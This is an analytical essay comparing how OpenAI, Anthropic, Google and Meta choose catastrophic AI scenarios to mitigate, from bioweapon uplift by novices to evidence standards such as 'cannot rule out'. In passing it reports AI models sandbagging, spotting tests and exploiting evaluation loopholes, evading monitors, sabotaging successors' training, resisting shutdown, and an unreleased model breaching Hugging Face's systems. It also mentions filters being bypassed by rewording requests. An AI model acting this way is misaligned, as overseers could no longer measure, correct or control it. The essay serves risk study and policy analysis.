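# What makes a catastrophic AI scenario plausible enough to require mitigation

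## What does it mean to call a catastrophic scenario plausible?

A catastrophic AI scenario describes a sequence of events in which an AI system causes harm on a very large scale, or helps a person cause it. Institutions differ on how large the harm must be. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

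People can easily describe more catastrophic scenarios than anyone could guard against. Every safeguard costs money, delays a product or takes a useful ability away from people who would have used it well, so somebody has to decide which scenarios deserve mitigation. Mitigation means any measure that lowers the chance or severity of the harm, including holding a model back. The decision usually depends largely on whether a scenario is considered "plausible". An institution's plausibility standard is the rule, written or unwritten, that it uses to apply that word.

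Companies already act on a scenario in which a person with basic scientific training and no experience of weapons follows an AI model's advice and makes a known biological weapon. Specialists call such a description a threat model because it specifies who causes the harm (a novice), by what route (a model's advice) and with what capabilities (a model good enough to make up for the expertise the novice lacks). The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts worked on, states that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not exclude this scenario.

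### Possible, plausible, probable

In *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, van der Helm (2006) observed that professional futurists often use "possible", "plausible" and "probable" interchangeably, and argued for keeping them distinct. An event is possible if nothing we know rules it out. It is plausible if someone can explain coherently how it could happen and there is some reason to take that explanation seriously. It is probable, in the technical sense, if someone can assign it a likelihood, even a tiny one, although everyday English reserves "probable" for things more likely than not.

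A catastrophic scenario is plausible when we can trace a path to it and have some reason to believe in that path, even if nobody has estimated its probability. Suppose someone is thinking of buying a house beside a river. A previous owner might have buried a drum of poison in the garden, but this is merely possible, because nothing suggests it or rules it out. A flood is plausible. The river has never flooded the street, but the town upstream has just paved over the meadows that used to soak up heavy rain, so the buyer can see how a wet week could put water in the kitchen. Nobody has estimated the probability of that flood, whereas insurers have counted thousands of burst pipes and can price next year's risk.

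The scenario of a novice with an AI model is roughly like that of the flood. No known barrier stops a model from passing on specialist knowledge, and there is evidence that some models have it. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Some experts respond that most novices would still fail because they would need equipment and controlled materials and would have to carry out difficult procedures. That is a serious objection to a high estimate of the danger, but it does not make the scenario incoherent. Its likelihood is still unknown. Calculating it would require knowing how many people want to try, how many of them would fail alone, and how many of those would succeed with a model. Law and ethics restrict the studies that could help, and governments often classify the relevant data.

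A coherent account needs a reason behind it because coherent stories are easy to invent. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told. If a scenario has six steps, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a chance of about 12% (0.7⁶). However, the same harm can usually come about by several routes, so refuting one story does not rule out the harm. This problem is familiar in climate research. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues, 2026) notes that many different social and economic futures could produce similar emissions, and it treats its own storylines as illustrations.

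It is debatable how cleanly plausibility can be separated from probability. OpenAI requires only an identifiable causal pathway to the harm, with no minimum likelihood. Van Vuuren and colleagues do set a minimum, calling a future plausible if its likelihood is "non-negligible", but they decline to quantify it and say that plausibility is a subjective judgment. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* argues against treating the two as an either/or choice, which seems right, because any good reason to take a scenario seriously is also a reason to think its likelihood is above zero. Someone can know that the likelihood is above zero without knowing whether it is one in a hundred or one in a million.

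Neither word helps with a harm that nobody has thought of, because there is no scenario to judge. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) propose going beyond both in risk assessment to account for such surprises.

### Three decisions that share a word

When people argue over whether a scenario is plausible enough to require mitigation, they are usually arguing about three decisions at once: whether the scenario is worth analysing, how likely it is and how bad it would be, and whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is acceptable.

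The European Union has a voluntary code of practice that AI developers can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, which covers the most advanced models, divides risk assessment into separate steps. A developer first identifies a model's large-scale risks and writes scenarios for each, then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards or keeps the model off the market, and repeats the process.

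Every developer's list must include four risks, however likely anyone thinks they are, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. The developer then estimates the risk, and the estimate can be as loose as the word "moderate" or as exact as a percentage range set against a sum in euros. When deciding whether the risk is acceptable, the developer must leave a safety margin, partly because tests may not reveal everything a model can do.

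Most of the evidence on the novice scenario bears on the estimate. In 2025 the organisation Active Site ran an eight-week trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. Some had access to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the rest only to the internet. All of them attempted harmless laboratory tasks that stood in for the dangerous work. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the groups. Some readers concluded that the barrier was hands-on skill, and others that the models of mid-2025 were too weak. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' conversations with the models and found a good deal of support for the second explanation. The models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. The researchers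 suggest that a new trial could therefore find a larger effect, though such a trial could also prove this forecast wrong.

The scenario remains plausible despite this evidence. The trial lowers the estimate for mid-2025 models, and the reanalysis raises it for newer ones. Whether the resulting risk is acceptable also depends on factors such as how well a model's filters work, how many people an attack could kill, and how much the safeguards cost. A break-even calculation can weigh these factors against each other.

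The dispute over loss of control shows the problem with calling a scenario implausible because a safeguard is expected to prevent it. In these scenarios, AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some experts find catastrophic versions of this implausible, either because they think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to identify and stop dangerous behaviour. If the capabilities can never exist, the scenario doesn't belong on the list of those that require mitigation. But if monitoring is what prevents the catastrophe, the scenario belongs on the list with monitoring as its mitigation, and somebody has to check that the monitoring works.

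The opposite mistake is to assume that every scenario on the list requires mitigation. A scenario can be coherent and well supported but so rare, mild, or well covered by existing safeguards that nothing more should be done. People who find AI safety standards too strict have a fair complaint when a developer or regulator concludes that a model must be restricted just because they can describe how a catastrophe would happen.

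### Two errors, and why AI hides them

An institution can err by preparing for something that could not happen or by ignoring something that could. The *International AI Safety Report* calls a version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. In the novice scenario, too little caution could lead to an epidemic, while too much means filters that hinder medical research, because much of the biology that could be used to cause an epidemic is also used in that research.

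Preparing for a catastrophe can be right even if the catastrophe never happens. A homeowner whose house never burns down was still right to buy insurance, provided that the house could have burned. Calling a scenario plausible is a claim about what could happen, so a record of what did happen isn't enough to show that the claim was wrong.

In many fields, experience corrects the worst misjudgments. Insurers that misprice flood cover, for example, lose customers or money. With AI the correction is weak, partly because there are so few past events to count. Evidence about risks from future capabilities comes largely from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. OpenAI accepts in its framework that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. If it installs them and no attack follows, that could be because the safeguards stopped one or because nobody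 tried.

Even near misses are hard to count. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, with biological misuse as one of seven areas. Volz wrote in the *New York Times* article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not tell whether the research it shut down was legitimate, since the kind of work that leads to vaccines can also help to engineer a dangerous pathogen. Each case might therefore be a foiled plot or an interrupted piece of legitimate science. The users were also scientists, so the cases are poor evidence about novices.

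A pressure vessel changes little in the six months after an inspection, but AI models improve so quickly that a finding of "too weak to matter" can go out of date in less time than it takes to run and publish a careful study. Newer models had overtaken those tested in the 2025 trial by the time Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis in November 2026. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they were issuing an update to the *International AI Safety Report* between editions because one report a year could not keep up.

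The source of the harm may also respond to the defences. Attackers look for weak points, and researchers have already got past models' filters by claiming a legitimate purpose or rewording their requests. A low rate of successful misuse under last year's safeguards is therefore weak evidence of what a determined person will manage once the weak points are widely known. Sometimes the source of the harm is the system being tested. Models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, and they find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. If a test finds no problem, the model may be safe, or it may have behaved differently because it was in a test.

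### Four practices with different jobs

Four fields have working methods for choosing scenarios, each developed for a particular purpose. AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. These policies set out which severe risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level of ability. Developers and operators of hazardous systems write safety cases to justify putting a system into use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Climate scientists write scenarios of future emissions and land use as inputs to climate models, so that many research groups can study the same futures. Engineers draw up a design basis, the set of accidents and natural events that a plant or machine must withstand, often with a numerical cut-off for events too rare to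 include.

These jobs call for different meanings of "plausible." Van Vuuren and colleagues include a scenario with emissions "as high as plausible" to show how the climate would respond at the edge of their range, though they expect it to be less likely than the scenarios in the middle. In contrast, once an accident enters a reactor's design basis, the owner has to pay for concrete, steel and pumps that will survive it. It could therefore be reasonable to include a sequence of events in a climate study but exclude it from a reactor design, even if everyone agreed on how likely it was.

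Like the reactor accident, the scenario of a novice with a model leads to safeguards that cost money and that users will notice. But a developer deciding how much to spend on them has no long record of failures to consult and, like the climate scientists, has to rely on a judgment about the future.

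## How do AI companies choose which scenarios to prepare for?

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI most closely watches risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. An area of model ability that creates such a risk becomes a "Tracked Category". OpenAI tests for that ability before each major release and describes levels of it, called capability thresholds. It must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches one.

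Anthropic, Google and Meta each go about this differently, so a scenario that one company prepares for may be missing from another's list.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI defines a risk as plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI (the most capable models) leads to severe harm. One risk that easily meets this definition is a novice making a known biological weapon with a model's help.

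Very few scenarios fail this test. Suppose a criminal uses a model to imitate the voice of a dam's chief engineer and persuades the night shift to open the gates above a city. This is plausible in OpenAI's sense because each step could lead to the next and thousands of people could drown. Nobody has to show that it is likely. If OpenAI is right not to have a category for this scenario, it must fail at least one of the other four criteria.

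A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model's abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", so nobody has to measure the harm itself. For biological weapons, OpenAI uses tests written by specialists that cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong. It is hard to think of a comparable test for the dam, because a model's skill at imitating voices is a poor guide to whether a particular crew would believe the call.

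OpenAI counts a risk as severe if there is a plausible threat model in which it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Both the epidemic and the flood could cause that much harm. OpenAI says it deliberately set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

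"Net new" is the most intricate of the five. It requires that nobody could bring about the outcome "as described" using tools from roughly 2021, without frontier AI. The description includes the scale, the kind of attacker and the cost. Expert teams could make biological weapons long before chatbots existed, so "an attacker releases a known pathogen" isn't net new, but "a novice releases a known pathogen" is. Whether a scenario passes can therefore depend on how specifically someone describes it. The dam scenario probably fails, because a good human impostor could have made the same call in 2021, though someone could argue that it passes because AI makes the attempt much cheaper.

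The fixed date also matters because, if OpenAI compared each new model with last year's, each might add only a little risk, and the total could grow for years without any of it counting as new.

Finally, the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or that there is no feasible way to repair it. An epidemic may be both. A slow harm can also qualify if it cannot be repaired once it has happened.

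### Why persuasion dropped out

OpenAI's earlier framework covered persuasion, but the 2025 version does not. Applying the criteria to a hypothetical scenario helps explain why. In this scenario, a political movement uses AI to hold millions of patient, personal conversations with voters and wins an election because of them.

It is easy to see how AI propaganda could swing an election, but harder to measure the risk. Researchers can test whether a conversation changes someone's mind, but the results may not closely match what happens to an electorate that also hears from family, newspapers and the other side. Propaganda is old, but this scenario could be net new because AI can produce it cheaply and at scale. The harm would not be instantaneous, and whether it could be remedied would depend on whether the winners allow another election.

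A manipulated election most clearly fails on severity, because it could do enormous damage without killing anyone or causing an identifiable financial loss. To reach thousands of deaths, we would have to add steps to the scenario, such as a war that the new government starts, and each added step makes that particular scenario less likely.

OpenAI gives essentially this reason, saying that the framework is for risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion does not fit. It adds that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

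There is a good argument for managing the risk of AI persuasion by monitoring models after release instead of setting capability thresholds. Thresholds suit dangerous knowledge that a company can detect before release and put behind a filter. Persuasiveness is hard to separate from writing clearly and understanding the reader, which users want. A test before release might show that a model is persuasive without showing that anyone will use it to corrupt an election, whereas monitoring after release could catch an actual campaign.

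Critics can reply that OpenAI ruled out mass persuasion in advance by measuring severity in deaths and dollars. That measure can't capture damage to elections or public debate, however large, so OpenAI never had to argue that mass persuasion was unlikely or mild. The objection to the severity threshold is sound, but it doesn't show that a capability threshold would have been the right remedy.

A year later, legal requirements led OpenAI to cover persuasion again. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. One of the document's four risk categories is "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference. The framework covers severe harms, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. These thresholds are lower than those in the Preparedness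 Framework, by a factor of at least 20 for deaths and at least 100 for losses. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, but says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage. It also says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

### Fast and slow loss of control

Another scenario involves no attack. Over a decade, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems do the work better and more cheaply. By the time the systems begin to pursue goals that nobody chose, the staff who could have checked their work have retired, and no one can take the work back.

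This could be as severe as any epidemic, and the tools of 2021 could not have caused it. But it fits the last criterion awkwardly, because nothing in it is instantaneous and people could still change course at almost any date before the end. At some point the harm becomes irremediable, though people may recognise that point only after it has passed. OpenAI could include the scenario by judging its end state, but it would be too late for safeguards by the time anyone observed that state.

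Measurement is the larger obstacle. Developers can test whether a model works for long periods without direction or hides things from its monitors, but they can't find out how much a government ministry has come to depend on a model by testing that model alone.

In 2025, OpenAI split its "Model Autonomy" category into three. It kept one of them, AI self-improvement, as a Tracked Category because it judged that a rapid acceleration in AI abilities would be plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. A model reaches the lower threshold, "High", if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. The upper threshold, "Critical", is fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be several months in which improvements as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 took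 a fifth as long as they did in 2024. OpenAI worries that its oversight would then fall behind and that people might lose control of the system.

OpenAI moved the other two parts to its second tier, Research Categories. Long-range Autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation is its ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources in ways that together cause severe harm. OpenAI said that the threat models for these categories were not yet mature enough for the closest scrutiny.

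The fast route to losing control therefore has a threshold, while the slow route has no category of its own. The threat model for self-improvement is not obviously more mature. OpenAI calls the consequences "hard-to-predict", and a model that copies itself to avoid shutdown is at least as easy to picture. But self-improvement is clearly convenient to measure, since a company can observe how fast its own research is going, and this seems to explain much of the difference in treatment.

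OpenAI also addresses loss of control under cybersecurity, another Tracked Category. A model that could break through OpenAI's technical barriers might leave the company unable to track any other risk. Once a model reaches the High cyber threshold, OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, calls this attention to internal use a great improvement but finds the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate.

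### What happens when nobody has a test

One objection to the "measurable" criterion is that a scenario is no less dangerous when nobody knows how to test for it. For example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk from the tracked list to the Research Categories, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. Those barriers are a reason to think the scenario is unlikely, but they don't show whether a pathway exists or a test is available.

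OpenAI has a practical reason to require that a risk be measurable. A threshold is a promise to act when a model reaches it. If no one can tell whether a model has reached it, the company will either ignore the promise or invoke it whenever it likes, and neither protects anyone. The Research Categories are supposed to cover the risks that this criterion excludes. For each category, OpenAI commits to developing threat models, working towards rigorous tests, and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible.

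OpenAI's planned responses vary in how much they cover. For Long-range Autonomy, it plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment from any model that is High or Critical in a Tracked Category. Leading models now meet that condition, so the requirement would apply to them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra as High or Critical in all three Tracked Categories. For nuclear risk, OpenAI plans to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. For autonomous replication, it plans only to make the risk a Tracked Category and sets no date for doing so.

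The Research Categories are a reasonable way to handle dangers that OpenAI has already named and that would appear alongside a danger it can measure. They are less suited to a danger that might appear alone, and they don't cover dangers that nobody has named. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another commentary, defends treating "unknown unknowns" as a threat category without having to identify them first. A checklist that begins with an identifiable pathway excludes such a category.

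Another Research Category, "sandbagging", covers models that perform differently in safety tests than they would in real use, for instance by hiding what they can do. If models learn to do this well, biological and cyber risks that are measurable today could become unmeasurable and no longer meet the criterion. OpenAI plans either to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. The second option amounts to preparing for a scenario without a reliable measurement, which suggests that the lack of a test doesn't necessarily rule a scenario out.

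OpenAI's later work supports the same conclusion. Once it had a legal reason to grade the risk of loss of control, OpenAI found a way to do so. Its 2026 legal framework describes three tiers, rising from a model that deceives only when heavily prompted to one that evades human control in ways monitors can't reliably detect. OpenAI calls most of this exploratory, and describing a tier does not provide a validated test for it.

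### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has a table of four situations that call for stronger safeguards, but Anthropic does not use a checklist to choose which scenarios to prepare for.

Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. The first is the novice scenario again, in which a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. In the second, a model replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, experts who number perhaps a few hundred worldwide, and a weapon that could do harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

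The third situation is a misaligned AI system in a high-stakes setting. People rely heavily on the system, which has wide access to sensitive assets and is moderately capable of pursuing goals by itself and of subterfuge. The threshold is met when it is "plausible" that such a system could use sabotage to make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

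The last is automated research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than the other fields. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

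Anthropic's thresholds are based on "capability or usage". Usage matters for the sabotage scenario because the same model could fall below the threshold when it helps with homework and above it when it reviews an AI company's code. OpenAI's categories start from what a model can do, so they capture growing reliance on a model less directly. Anthropic's threshold still covers only part of the gradual scenario, because it requires sabotage, and a government could lose the ability to run itself without any system sabotaging anything.

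Anthropic also gives no number for severity. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms from advanced AI, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and says it means the phrase in its plain sense. This avoids the problem with OpenAI's units, since a collapse of democratic government could qualify even without a death toll. It also leaves more to the reader's judgment. For example, readers could disagree about whether a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 would be a destabilisation of global systems or a disaster that those systems survived.

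Anthropic can keep a scenario on its list even without a settled test for it. The company says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it asks for a strong argument about safety instead. It concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

Anthropic's table has some surprising omissions compared with the other companies' lists. It has no row for cyberattacks, political persuasion or nuclear weapons, although weapons development appears among the fields of automated research. Anthropic says that it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage rules and its research on social effects deal with other concerns. The policy doesn't give a general rule for choosing threat models, but Anthropic promises to publish its criteria in regular Risk Reports.

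### Google's two levels of harm

Google starts with a wide range of possible risks and narrows it. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), it draws on what its models can do and tend to do, its own lists of risks, its staff's expertise, and outside research. From these, it picked the areas where it thought serious harm "may be most likely to arise": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for AI research and misalignment.

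Google then identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum set of abilities it would need to do so. That set becomes a Critical Capability Level. For weapons, a model reaches this level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

"Expected" harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a scenario with an intact pathway but a tiny chance of happening adds little to it. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by one in a million, expected harm would rise by 0.01 deaths a year. If it raised the chance by one in a hundred, expected harm would rise by 100 deaths a year. Both attacks are plausible by OpenAI's definition. Google does not publish such a calculation or say what number counts as severe,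 so its approach may differ less from OpenAI's in practice than the wording suggests.

Since April 2026 Google has also had Tracked Capability Levels, for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. (These are unrelated to OpenAI's Tracked Categories.) One covers weapons, and the other covers "stealth and situational awareness", meaning that a model understands its circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it will seriously undermine human control. Google reserves its Critical levels in this area for models that have substantially sped up AI progress or could replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities. A lower tier is useful for scenarios like loss of control because the company can start to respond before it can fully explain how the worst case would happen.

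Google keeps manipulation on its list, at a level it labels "exploratory". A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google agrees that such harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself, but treats this only as a reason against expensive security measures. Under OpenAI's criteria, a harm that is both slow and reparable cannot become a Tracked Category. Google's approach keeps somebody working on the problem, but "exploratory" entries could pile up without anyone ever having to act on them.

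### Meta works backwards from the outcome

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, starts with catastrophic outcomes that Meta wants to prevent, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. Meta then describes threat scenarios that could produce each outcome and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry one out.

OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework helped shape its own criteria, which closely resemble Meta's. Meta requires an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It has no separate criterion for measurement, but its definition of "plausible" requires a causal pathway and at least one threat scenario along it that Meta can simulate, so a scenario that no one can simulate is implausible by definition. OpenAI's wording is better here because it allows a company to admit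 that a danger is plausible even if the company has no test for it.

One advantage of starting from outcomes is that a company committed to preventing a harm has a reason to look for every route to it. A company that starts from a list of abilities may stop once it has tested those. But Meta can only work backwards from outcomes it has thought of. In the 2025 version of its framework, these all concerned cybersecurity or chemical and biological weapons, and did not include loss of control, AI self-improvement or political persuasion. The cybersecurity outcomes did include large-scale fraud, which builds up from many small losses.

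All four companies prepare for a novice with a biological weapon, whom they describe in similar terms. They differ on harms that are slow, do not kill people directly, or begin with the AI system itself. Much of this difference comes from the filters they use to choose scenarios. A company can exclude mass persuasion by counting deaths, or loss of control by requiring a simulation, without judging how likely either is.

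OpenAI's filters may change soon. In August 2026, news had recently broken that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical cyber threshold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its current framework. In *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, Axios described the rewrite of that framework as already under way.

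The breach was far below the severity line, but it resembled the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had placed in its second tier. It also happened during testing, whereas OpenAI had tied many of its 2025 safeguards to release. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training from rewards) and all evaluations in which models above a certain ability use tools. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a new framework, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) still uses the same three Tracked Categories.

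| Framework | Severity line | Test of plausibility | Scenarios left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | An identifiable causal pathway | Persuasion; nuclear weapons and autonomous replication are in the research tier only |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | The risk is "foreseeable and material" | None of the main scenarios above, but manipulation has no developed tiers |
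| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | No number; existential threats or destabilised global systems are the examples | No general test in the policy | Cyberattacks, persuasion and nuclear weapons have no threshold of their own |
| Google, version 3.1 (2026) | No number; "severe", with a lower tier for "significant" harm | A main foreseeable path to harm | Gradual dependence on AI without stealth or accelerated AI research |
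| Meta (2025) | No number; large-scale, devastating and possibly irreversible harm | A causal pathway and a scenario that Meta can simulate | Persuasion, loss of control, AI self-improvement and nuclear weapons |

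## How much evidence should trigger mitigation?

After a company has chosen its scenarios and thresholds, it has to decide whether a particular model has reached a threshold. When test results are unclear, as they often are, the decision depends on what has to be proved. The company can require safeguards once someone has shown that the model is dangerous, or it can use the cannot-rule-out standard and require them once the evidence no longer shows that the model is below the threshold.

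Anthropic wrote the cannot-rule-out standard into its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The company had to show that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

### One trial, two decisions

The two rules disagree about results like those from Active Site's trial with 153 novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that access to the models would multiply the success rate on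 a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a doubling of novices' success rate. (Anthropic's wording, "significantly help", gives no number.) If someone must first show danger, the company adds no safeguards, because the data are compatible with no effect. Under the cannot-rule-out standard, it adds them, because the data are also compatible with a doubling. Both decisions are consistent with the data. If the threshold were a tripling, neither rule would require safeguards, because the interval's upper bound is 2.62.

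A larger trial would narrow the interval but would be expensive. By the usual formula, a trial needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6% to 12%. That is more than four times as many people as took part in this trial, which already ran for 39 four-hour sessions.

The choice of rule affects who wants to pay for better tests. If safeguards are required only when someone shows danger, a company can release its model after an inconclusive result, so it has little reason to fund a better test. Under the cannot-rule-out standard, an inconclusive result costs the company money, which gives it a reason to fund one. This is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on developers, who also have the easiest access to their own models.

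### Safeguards before proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), designed mainly to keep a novice from using a model to make a weapon. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the threshold to rule out that need. Opus 4 did clearly better on some tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

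The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. Anthropic also paid people who reported ways around the classifiers. It used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic expected the classifiers to require moderate extra computing and to block some legitimate requests. It said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

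OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and turned on the safeguards for that level, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had set out its plans for stronger safeguards and wider testing in June, when its models were approaching that level, as it recalled in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

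Anthropic had also begun preparing after it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before it needed to. A company that already has a working filter can act much more easily while it is still uncertain about the risk.

### When the quick tests stopped helping

Many quick tests can rule out a danger but can't establish it. For example, under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would consider its AI research thresholds not reached as long as a model could not complete, on its own, a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that could do those tasks would need harder tests to determine whether it had reached a threshold.

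By early 2026 this approach was becoming difficult to apply. Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy updates page on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two research thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But it added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required an argument about such risks only for models past the threshold.

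Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) described a similar "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to argue strongly that it was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

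Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had introduced the safeguards as a precaution and said it might reverse them. No one has settled whether the risk was high, but Anthropic has kept the safeguards and committed in its current policy to maintaining or improving them.

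### From fixed levels to written arguments

Anthropic described this ambiguity while announcing a complete rewrite of its policy. The old policy required Anthropic to apply the safeguards for a given safety level when a model reached the matching threshold, and committed it not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. The policy specified ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined.

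The change came partly because nobody could write a sensible list of controls for models several generations away. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls such lists "overly rigid" and says it is better to specify what a developer should have to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. Anthropic had already moved in this direction in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began requiring a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds.

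Combining the cannot-rule-out standard with very demanding safeguards created a more serious problem. The higher levels would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed thieves. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which describes its own top security standard as "currently not possible". An unclear test result could therefore have obliged Anthropic to stop development, perhaps for years, while its competitors carried on.

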